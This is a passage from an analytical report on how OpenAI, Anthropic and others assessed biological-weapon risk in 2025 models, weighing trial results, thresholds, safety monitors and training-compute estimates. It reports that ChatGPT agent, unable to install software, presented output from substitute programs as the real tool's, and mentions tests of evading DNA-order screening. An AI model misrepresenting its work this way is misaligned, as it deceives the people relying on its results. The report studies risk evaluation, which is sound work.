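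The Medium rating applies to GPT-4.5 as OpenAI released it, with the usual fine-tuning on examples and human feedback but without the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced the o-series. The biological scores might have been much higher if OpenAI had added that training to such a large base model, but the system card has no results for such a version. The rating is good evidence that a very large amount of pre-training was not enough by itself to bring a model to High, but only weak evidence that a model with the same total compute, divided differently between pre-training and reasoning, would also have stayed below High.

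### April 2025: o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro

By April OpenAI had replaced the four ratings with a framework under which it mainly assessed whether a model had reached High. It first applied this framework to o3 and o4-mini, and determined that neither had reached High. It repeated its February warning that its models were close to being able to help novices and would probably cross the threshold soon.

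The test results put both models close to the threshold. Helpful-only versions of both scored above 20% on every stage of the long questions, and OpenAI noted that this test was nearing saturation. The helpful-only o3 with browsing was the first OpenAI model to beat the median expert on the faulty protocols. No version of either model reached the expert consensus score of 54% on that test or 80% on the tacit-knowledge test. These were the only human baselines in OpenAI's published set that its models had not yet reached, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much these two baselines counted in the decision.

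Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and Google DeepMind judged that it had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Ho and Berg considered the testing behind this verdict less comprehensive than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. By their count, automatically marked question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, compared with half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. High scores on such questions are hard to interpret, so a verdict based mostly on them is weaker than Anthropic's verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also drew on trials with people.

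### The training compute of the group

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has a number for only five of the models in this group:

| Model | Verdict | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No formal verdict; mild uplift at most | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | Below Anthropic's threshold | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | Low | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
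| o1 | Medium or below | No figure | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below CBRN-3 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Deep research | Medium | Not listed | None |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No critical capability level reached | No figure | Speculative |
| o3 | Not High | No figure | Speculative |
| o4-mini | Not High | Probably below 10^25 | None |

Epoch AI inferred the training compute of three of the five models, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores, so using those estimates to test whether compute predicts ability would be circular. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and running time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from the reported cost. The Claude 3 Opus estimate has some independent support, since Epoch AI describes that model's compute as known to be similar to GPT-4's.

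When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024, it used a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o's training compute. In the same analysis, it presumed that OpenAI had built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. If o1 started from GPT-4o and reasoning training added the assumed maximum of 30%, its total would be at most about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Apart from GPT-4.5, every cleared model with a usable estimate probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

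### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too low. The best evidence for this is Epoch AI's own work on OpenAI's spending, in which it estimated a 10th and a 90th percentile for the size of the training cluster, the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI thinks training probably ran from May to September 2024. The table converts these inputs into operations using the H100's 16-bit peak speed and a utilisation of 40%.

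| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Training compute at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The geometric midpoint of the compute range is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation at the low end and 50% at the high end widens the range to between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. But the smallest estimate of cluster size and the shortest estimate of run length are unlikely both to be right. If the errors in cluster size and run length are independent and roughly log-normal, an 80% interval at 40% utilisation is narrower, at about 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

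None of these ranges includes 6.4 × 10^25. To match it, OpenAI would have had to run 40,000 chips for only 47 days, or for 90 days at 21% utilisation.

Cost gives a partial check on estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, since Epoch AI's cost figures probably draw on some of the same evidence. Epoch AI's article comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 used $200 million as an illustrative cost of pre-training GPT-4.5, but a footnote put the model's cost slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million would buy 3.6 × 10^26.

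Less precise evidence also suggests a large training run. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, reports estimates that the model used about ten times GPT-4's compute, based on five times the parameters and twice the data, but notes that OpenAI had released no supporting numbers. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 by ten gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The notes collected in *GPT 4.5* include a remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, that OpenAI had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Epoch AI's chip count relies largely on one Microsoft site in Arizona, so it may be too low, although training across sites can also reduce utilisation. The "10x" in the system card refers to an improvement over GPT-4 in computational efficiency, so it is not evidence of scale.

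The benchmark method, which infers training compute from scores, probably gave a low figure for GPT-4.5 because the model did not score as well as one of its size should have. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that two former employees said OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad improvement the name would have implied. OpenAI at first wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours.

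Epoch AI's list gives only the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But its entry for a later model describes both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" in scale, which fits the hardware estimate much better. For comparisons with the models of summer 2025, a range of 1 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP is more defensible than the listed figure. With that range, GPT-4.5 is the only cleared model in the group that probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

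### Grok 3 and the missing verdict

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the figure high-precision, because xAI and Musk had disclosed a good deal about the hardware and training time. That is about twelve times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and near the top of the range for GPT-4.5.

No published biological-risk determination exists for Grok 3. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no information from xAI about whether it had tested any of its models for biological risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, including xAI. xAI may have tested Grok 3 privately and found little to worry about, or it may not have tested the model at all. Releasing Grok 3 doesn't establish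 that it was harmless, since a company with no published finding could just as easily have released a dangerous model.

Any proposed compute line depends heavily on how an analyst treats Grok 3. Counting it as cleared would push the line above 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP without any test results to support the change. Counting it as dangerous because of its size would assume the relationship between compute and risk that the analyst is trying to test. Leaving it out is the only sound choice, but GPT-4.5 then sets the top of the comparison group, and its compute is uncertain by a factor of about five and OpenAI never trained it to reason.

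## May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It released Opus 4, the larger model, under the ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the standard it had used for every earlier Claude model. Anthropic tested both models at about the same time and in much the same way, so they make a cleaner comparison than any two models from different companies.

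Anthropic did not find that either model had crossed CBRN-3. It wrote that it could not rule out that further testing would show Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to need the stronger safeguards. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who did not claim to know that Opus 4 was risky but said "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

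Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and reported the results, and a second internal team criticised the report before the decision. The Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the decision-makers received the highest score any snapshot had reached. Most of the published figures are for the released models.

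### The acquisition trial

A controlled trial came closest to the wording of the threshold because it measured what people could do with a model's help. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Anthropic put them into groups of 8 to 10. Each person had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with its longer reasoning mode and research tools, but no hints on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

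| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| With Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier trial, new rubric) | Not given | 1.53 |

Uplift here is a group's average score divided by the control group's. All participants, with or without a model, had critical failures, meaning mistakes that would make a plan fail in practice. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reported that people using the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of these failures than the control group.

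Before the trial, Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both thresholds come from an analysis of how much uplift would matter in a real-world trial, with real materials and laboratory work. Anthropic had already applied them to written plans in February, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and called this conservative.

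The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, could be met in a real-world trial, where help from a model might raise a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. It can't be met on a written plan if the control group averages 25%, because the highest possible uplift is then 4. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on LessWrong, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. In a reply on the same page, someone speaking for the people doing the measuring concedes that the metric is odd in this respect and adds that they measure uplift in several ways.

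Anthropic also gave an alternative upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This is reachable if it means an average score of 80%, the mark Anthropic had registered in advance for the February trial. Anthropic had said then that an average below 50% suggested several key steps were wrong. The Sonnet 4 group averaged below 50%, and the Opus 4 group averaged between 50% and 80%.

### Why 2.53 was too close

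Opus 4 technically passed, since its result of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic said this was too close to rule out ASL-3, and there are good reasons to agree.

One is the small size of the groups. The Opus 4 group would have reached an uplift of 2.8 if it had averaged 70% instead of 63%. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of about 4 points. The 90% interval for Opus 4's uplift is then roughly 1.9 to 3.4, which includes the bar. For Sonnet 4, the interval is about 1.2 to 2.3, which is below the bar. On the same assumptions, the 21-point gap between the two assisted groups is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

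The grading was another source of uncertainty. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model's help, the average score rose from 24% to 50% among outside participants and from 27% to 57% among Anthropic's own employees. Deloitte later updated its rubric, and the same model's uplift fell to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter. Opus 4 was only about a tenth below the bar. If the old rubric would have raised its result in the same proportion, its uplift would have been about 3.5. Anthropic left both bars unchanged when the rubric was updated.

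Anthropic's policy also required the company to allow for improvements that others might make to the model over the following months. A seven-point margin on one trial leaves little room for gains from a better prompt or extra fine-tuning.

The trial left out laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence, and no one produced a plan without a critical failure, so 2.53 is not an estimate of how much more likely an attack would be to succeed.

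### Expert red-teaming and the long virology tasks

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days, using both standard and helpful-only versions. There was no pass mark, and Anthropic asked them to report whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, although the model did poorly in other key parts. Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several of Anthropic's outside partners reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

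Both models still made critical errors that, according to Anthropic, would have prevented real-world success "for many actors". In February, Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors in nearly the same words, but without that qualification. The newer wording leaves open the possibility that some actors might have succeeded despite the errors.

On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.720, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Neither model fell below the 50% rule-out mark on either task, and only Opus 4 passed the 80% rule-in mark, on the first task. The scores summarise five attempts at each task. Sonnet 4 refused part of the second task, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model for that part.

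How a model scores against these marks depends on the version of the evaluation. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on what Anthropic then described as a single evaluation with 13 subtasks. That is higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, yet Anthropic reported in May that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring in between, but it kept the marks at 50% and 80%. Comparing models that Anthropic tested together is therefore more reliable than comparing any one score with a mark.

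### Tests that showed no rise

On other tests, Opus 4 was little better than its predecessor, or no better at all:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above experts | Slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% (expert average) |
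| Creative biology: average score | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | None |
| Computational biology: tasks clearly below the rule-out mark | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Differs by task |

Deloitte staff wrote the 33 knowledge questions, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. Anthropic considers the scores unreliable for that reason, and a difference of one question is too small to be meaningful anyway. The updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, also scored 18.

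The mark on this test is hard to defend. It required a model to match or beat people with relevant doctorates on more than 80% of the questions, but a model exactly as good as those experts would be expected to do so on only about half. CBRN-3 concerns help to people with an undergraduate science degree, who could gain a lot from an adviser with expert knowledge, even one that fell far short of the mark. Scores of 17 and 18 are about what one would expect from a model at the experts' level, so they are weak evidence of safety.

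Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test could no longer show that any of the three models was below the biological-risk threshold.

Two further tests gave mixed results. The first used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research, and Anthropic's threshold for this test was matching humans on all four. Opus 4 matched them on three but fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading figures. The second tested whether models could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every model completed some steps, but none completed the whole task.

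The tests of creative and computational biology were meant for the higher ASL-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with helpful-only snapshots also found Opus 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at helping specialists with new threats. Opus 4 thus improved most clearly on its predecessor in long, multi-step tasks, including those in which it worked alongside a novice, while its specialist knowledge seems to have changed much less.

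### The case for clearing Sonnet 4

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 drew more criticism than its caution over Opus 4. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that Anthropic never explained how it determined that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic repeatedly said the model was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. AI Lab Watch also calls the marks for the acquisition trial and the knowledge questions "absurd", and notes that in February Anthropic had declared LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but did not mention this when it reported the Claude 4 results.

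The results on the virology tasks support the first complaint. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out mark on both tasks, and on the second its score was closer to Opus 4's than to 50%. Anthropic wrote that it believed Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark, which is true, but the rule-out mark is the relevant one for clearing a model. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic nonetheless stated that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the level of concern.

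The trial and the red-teaming give the decision better support. The uplift of 1.70 is well below 2.8 and close to the 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared. However, Anthropic had tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its determination.

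On this evidence, Sonnet 4 was only slightly more dangerous than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its clearance is therefore about as sound as the earlier model's, which rested mainly on failed plans and expert judgement.

### A decision taken in advance

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to its "next, most advanced model" whatever its capabilities, so the choice was made before Anthropic knew how Opus 4 would perform. It wanted the protections ready before its policy might require them, and it expected to need several rounds of refinement. The policy allows Anthropic to apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it.

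The ASL-3 safeguards are weak evidence about Opus 4's capabilities, because Anthropic decided in advance to apply them. It would have released the model under ASL-3 even if Opus 4 had scored no higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on any test.

Anthropic gave slightly different accounts of the order of events in two documents. In the system card, it wrote that its failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities led to the precautionary decision. In the announcement of the safeguards, it wrote that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the lead-up to the release. The accounts are consistent if the company had already chosen ASL-3 and the tests confirmed that choice, but in that case the tests did not cause the decision.

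Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the danger is more informative than the safeguards, because the company could have applied ASL-3 for practice while saying that Opus 4 was clearly below the threshold, much as it had said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the statement reflects the amount of testing as well as the model's ability, and the company put less effort into clearing Opus 4. According to the system card, Anthropic's testers concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. With safeguards for Opus 4 already planned, the company had little reason to use scarce expert time to show that the model did not need them.

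The advance decision covered only the most advanced model, so Sonnet 4's clearance depended on its test results. Bad enough results would have obliged Anthropic to put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well.

Opus 4 was not the most capable model on the market either. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4* gives the model 143 on an index of general capability, fourth among the models Epoch AI was tracking at its release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 141. An OpenAI model released on 16 April 2025 has 147, and a Google DeepMind model released on 31 March has 144. At the time, both companies still placed their newest models below their thresholds. General capability is only a rough guide to biological risk, but the index suggests that Anthropic acted first because it was more cautious or better prepared, not because its model was far ahead.

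In September 2025 Anthropic still described the safeguards as precautionary and said it had applied them only to the Opus 4 family. That family included Claude Opus 4.1, an August update. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 scored close to Opus 4 on automated tests and that Anthropic kept it under ASL-3 as a precaution, without new trials or red-teaming.

### Training compute

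Anthropic described the data and methods behind the two models but published nothing about their size, the chips used or the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and that Sonnet 4 took 5.0 × 10^25. It labels both figures speculative.

Epoch AI reasons from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP is just above the top of the range. Opus 4 is a larger model, so Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic used more compute to train it than to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and says the amount could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

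Each step in this chain is plausible, but none involves a measurement of either Claude 4 model. The starting point is inferred from benchmark scores, with some support from Dario Amodei's remark about cost. The stated range for Opus 4 spans only a factor of four, which is narrow for so little evidence, whereas a speculative estimate in Epoch AI's main database can be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. The range is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to Grok 3, since its top is less than half of Epoch AI's figure for that model.

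It is therefore unclear whether training Opus 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP. The central estimate is above that level, but the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. Grok 3, released three months earlier, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, so Opus 4 would have been one of the first few if it also exceeded that level.

Prices give a weak independent clue to the ratio of the two models' training compute. *Claude 4 You* lists Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times the price of Sonnet 4. A commenter on *Claude 4 You* says that five probably overstates the difference in running costs, which might be only about twofold. Running costs, like training compute per token, rise roughly with the number of active parameters. If Anthropic trained both models on the same number of tokens, Opus 4 would have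 taken two to five times the compute of Sonnet 4. The ratio would be higher if Opus 4 was trained on more tokens. But prices also include a profit margin, which may differ between the two models.

### The two models side by side

If Sonnet 4 took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 implies that Opus 4 took 1 to 4 times as much compute, with a central value of 3. An error in the Sonnet 4 figure would change this ratio, although some errors would affect both models' estimates and cancel out.

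The comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 holds more constant than any other from 2025. The same company trained both models, using public web data up to March 2025 and the same general methods. The same testers applied the same threshold, and Deloitte graded both sets of plans. This largely removes the differences in caution and definitions that complicate every comparison between companies.

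Claude Opus 4, which probably took more compute than Claude Sonnet 4, gave novices more help, with an uplift of 2.53 against 1.70. It also did better on the long virology tasks and worried the experts more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the same pattern, with the lowest central estimate of compute and the lowest uplift. But its compute estimate spans a factor of about ten, so its true compute could have been higher than that of Sonnet 4 or even Opus 4. Compute and uplift may rise together, but three models from one family, with such uncertain figures, are not enough to estimate how steeply.

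The pattern of scores also does not look like a simple effect of scale. In OpenAI's tests, the very large GPT-4.5 had done best on questions about recognising facts and worse on those that required working out an answer. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons-knowledge questions but much better on extended work. The knowledge tests may have been too noisy or too nearly saturated to show a difference. Or Anthropic may have given Opus 4 more reinforcement learning on long tasks, so that post-training could account for much of the gap. Anthropic has not said how it divided either model's compute between pre-training and post-training.

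Two other facts complicate the comparison. The trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which probably made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic also trained both models partly on data it had generated internally. If a larger model produced some of Sonnet 4's data, the capability gap between the two could be smaller than the difference in compute alone would suggest.

Anthropic had reserved ASL-3 in advance for its most advanced model, and the most advanced model in a family is usually the one with the most training compute. The larger model would therefore have received the safeguards even if the biological tests had found no difference between the two models. So although the two determinations seem to place a dividing line for Anthropic's models between 5.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, only the test scores can count as evidence that more compute brought more danger.

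## June to August 2025: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It made the same decision about GPT-5 three weeks later. Both models scored close to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had rated Medium. These determinations are therefore harder to connect with training compute than Anthropic's are.

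### The warning of 18 June

On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level but gave no date. Heidecke worried about people without a biology background reproducing threats that experts already know well, which is the danger High describes. He did not think models could yet create unknown threats.

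OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in laboratory studies of whether novices could succeed at harmless substitute tasks, but was already putting safeguards in place. By the time it published test results for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had forecast that a model would reach the High threshold and had built much of the safeguards such a model would require.

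### The argument from small gains

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. It combines deep research, OpenAI's agent for writing reports from web sources, with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for the user. It can also run code and connect to outside services such as Google Drive.

In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It followed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and treated the launch as High anyway. Its argument has five steps:

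1. OpenAI's previous models were already "on the cusp" of High.
2. ChatGPT agent is somewhat better than those models.
3. Each recent gain may look minor by itself.
4. Several minor gains can together take a model across the threshold.
5. The tests cannot settle whether that has happened, so OpenAI applies the safeguards now.

The argument addresses a real problem with imprecise tests. Suppose dangerous ability were scored from 0 to 100, the threshold was 60, the tests were accurate to within 10 points, and each new model gained 3 points. A company could clear any model that measured below 50, but it could prove that a model had crossed the threshold only if it measured above 70. About seven releases would fall between those two marks, and none would look very different from the one before. A company that waited for proof would release three or four models above the threshold without the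 safeguards. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI was in a similar position, with gains smaller than the uncertainty of its tests.

OpenAI was less consistent about what it had to prove. Its framework defines High as enabling novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The system card's phrase, "severe biological harm", is arguably narrower, because a known threat need not cause harm on that scale. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on LessWrong, reproduces a statement by Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, that defines High more loosely. It covers any model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse before safety controls, "even if risk isn't certain". Under that definition, a model that might be dangerous already meets the threshold, so calling it High is not a precaution.

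Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision more forcefully. According to *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), he called the risk "very real" and said that without safeguards the agent could give advice closer to a subject-matter expert's. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He also said he could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

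*GPT Agent Is Standing By* supports the decision because a company should use such safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran also praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but thinks the real test is how well the protections work in practice.

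Those protections include two automated monitors that check all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then blocks or allows the response. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier found 96% of biology-related content. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Ordinary traffic is easier to judge, and the agent is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but 84% is well below the "near perfection" that Heidecke had told Axios such systems would need.

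### The agent's results beside o3's

OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of the agent, mostly with the questions it had used for o3. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, ran a separate assessment.

| Test | ChatGPT agent and o3 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a threat | Both above 20% on every stage | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, one correct option | Agent no higher than earlier models | 40% (average), below every model |
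| Faulty protocols, open answers | Agent highest | 42% (median expert) and 54% (consensus), above every model |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Both between the two human marks | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (consensus) |
| SecureBio's 15 hard virology questions | Both did badly | At least one expert answered each correctly |
| SecureBio's 10 hard literature questions | Agent 4 correct, o3 1.5 on average | None given |

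The agent's best ranking in OpenAI's own tests was on the faulty protocols, and that ranking depends on how carefully OpenAI prevented models from looking up the answers. In April, OpenAI reported a score of 43% for the helpful-only o3 with browsing. By July, it had done more to remove contaminated results and reported a lower score for o3. The agent scored below 42%, which was higher than o3's revised score but lower than its original one.

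The gap is wider on SecureBio's literature questions, but there were only ten of them. If the agent had the same 15% chance as o3 of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 typically answered wrongly, which may have made o3 look worse than it was. If o3's true average was 2.5 correct answers instead of 1.5, an equally able model would get four or more right about 22% of the time. OpenAI does not state whether o3 could search the web in these runs. If it could not, the result measures access to the literature as well as skill in using it.

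SecureBio's broader finding fits that explanation. Its eight testers found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that gained little from collecting and analysing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that gained a lot. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours found that it cited publications, including obscure ones, more accurately than earlier models did. They could also combine several related requests in one conversation and get a complete answer, whereas earlier models had needed more separate steps.

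The tools did not help on every test. The agent only partly succeeded on a simulated acquisition task, although it avoided an error that had stopped most earlier models. On another task, it could not install the required software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. The agent scored below o3 on two other question sets, but OpenAI seems to have changed the product during that testing, and the agent began to answer after a single short step of reasoning.

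OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it performed about as well as a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults and incomplete responses.

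The experts' view of who would benefit matters more for the threshold. They thought the agent could most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. Someone with only an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still lack practical skills, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars because of the agent's mistakes. The experts thought the real danger would come from a resourceful novice who kept trying.

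These results are mixed evidence for High, which concerns people with basic training, because the agent seemed to help most those who already knew more than that. They are also experts' opinions after a few hours of use. OpenAI listed no trial like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, which compared novices working with and without the model. The results support OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out High, and its admission that it had not shown that the agent reached High.

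### Where the argument would have led with o3

OpenAI could have made the same argument in April. It had first described its models as on the cusp in February, when it rated deep research Medium, and o3 improved on deep research. Deep research scored 28% on the faulty protocols, and OpenAI reported 43% for the helpful-only o3 with browsing. Even with the later correction, whose size OpenAI did not state, that gain was probably at least as large as the agent's gain over o3. OpenAI still found that o3 did not reach High, while repeating that its models were on the cusp.

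Applied consistently from February, the argument would have made o3 the first High model, three months before ChatGPT agent. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two days after it published the February warning, but GPT-4.5 did no better overall than deep research on the biological tests, so there was no gain to add. OpenAI had not applied the phrase to any model before deep research.

OpenAI justified its decision by citing an "incremental improvement" rather than a new ability. SecureBio found that the agent's ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities. OpenAI might therefore argue that the agent differed from o3 in kind, although o3 could also browse.

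A better explanation is that the safeguards were ready by July. OpenAI had only early versions of them on o3, and in June it described using that experience to improve its monitoring systems and human review. Their readiness was a sensible reason to act in July and might also excuse OpenAI for not acting in April, but it is not evidence that the agent was more dangerous than o3.

Treating o3 as High in April would not have been absurd. Under the argument, a company should apply safeguards when it can no longer tell which side of the threshold a model is on, and OpenAI's language suggests it already could not tell with o3. So o3 is a poor example of a model safely below the threshold, even though OpenAI formally classified it as below High.

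### GPT-5 and the next updates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. It is a system of several models, with a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated gpt-5-thinking as High for biological risk and repeated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

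For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had relied on an improvement over earlier models, but it had little improvement to cite for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was treating the model as High mainly to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable.

In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as its predecessors. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on the faulty protocols, and o3 still had the highest on the tacit-knowledge questions. No model matched the median expert on the first test or the expert consensus on the second. For the virology questions, OpenAI switched to a harder format in which several options could be correct, and every model scored above the median expert's 22.1%.

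OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which is harder to pass by searching because its material is not online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other scientists and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. gpt-5-thinking scored highest of the models tested, only one percentage point above o3.

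SecureBio ran each of its question sets ten times on the standard versions of both models:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
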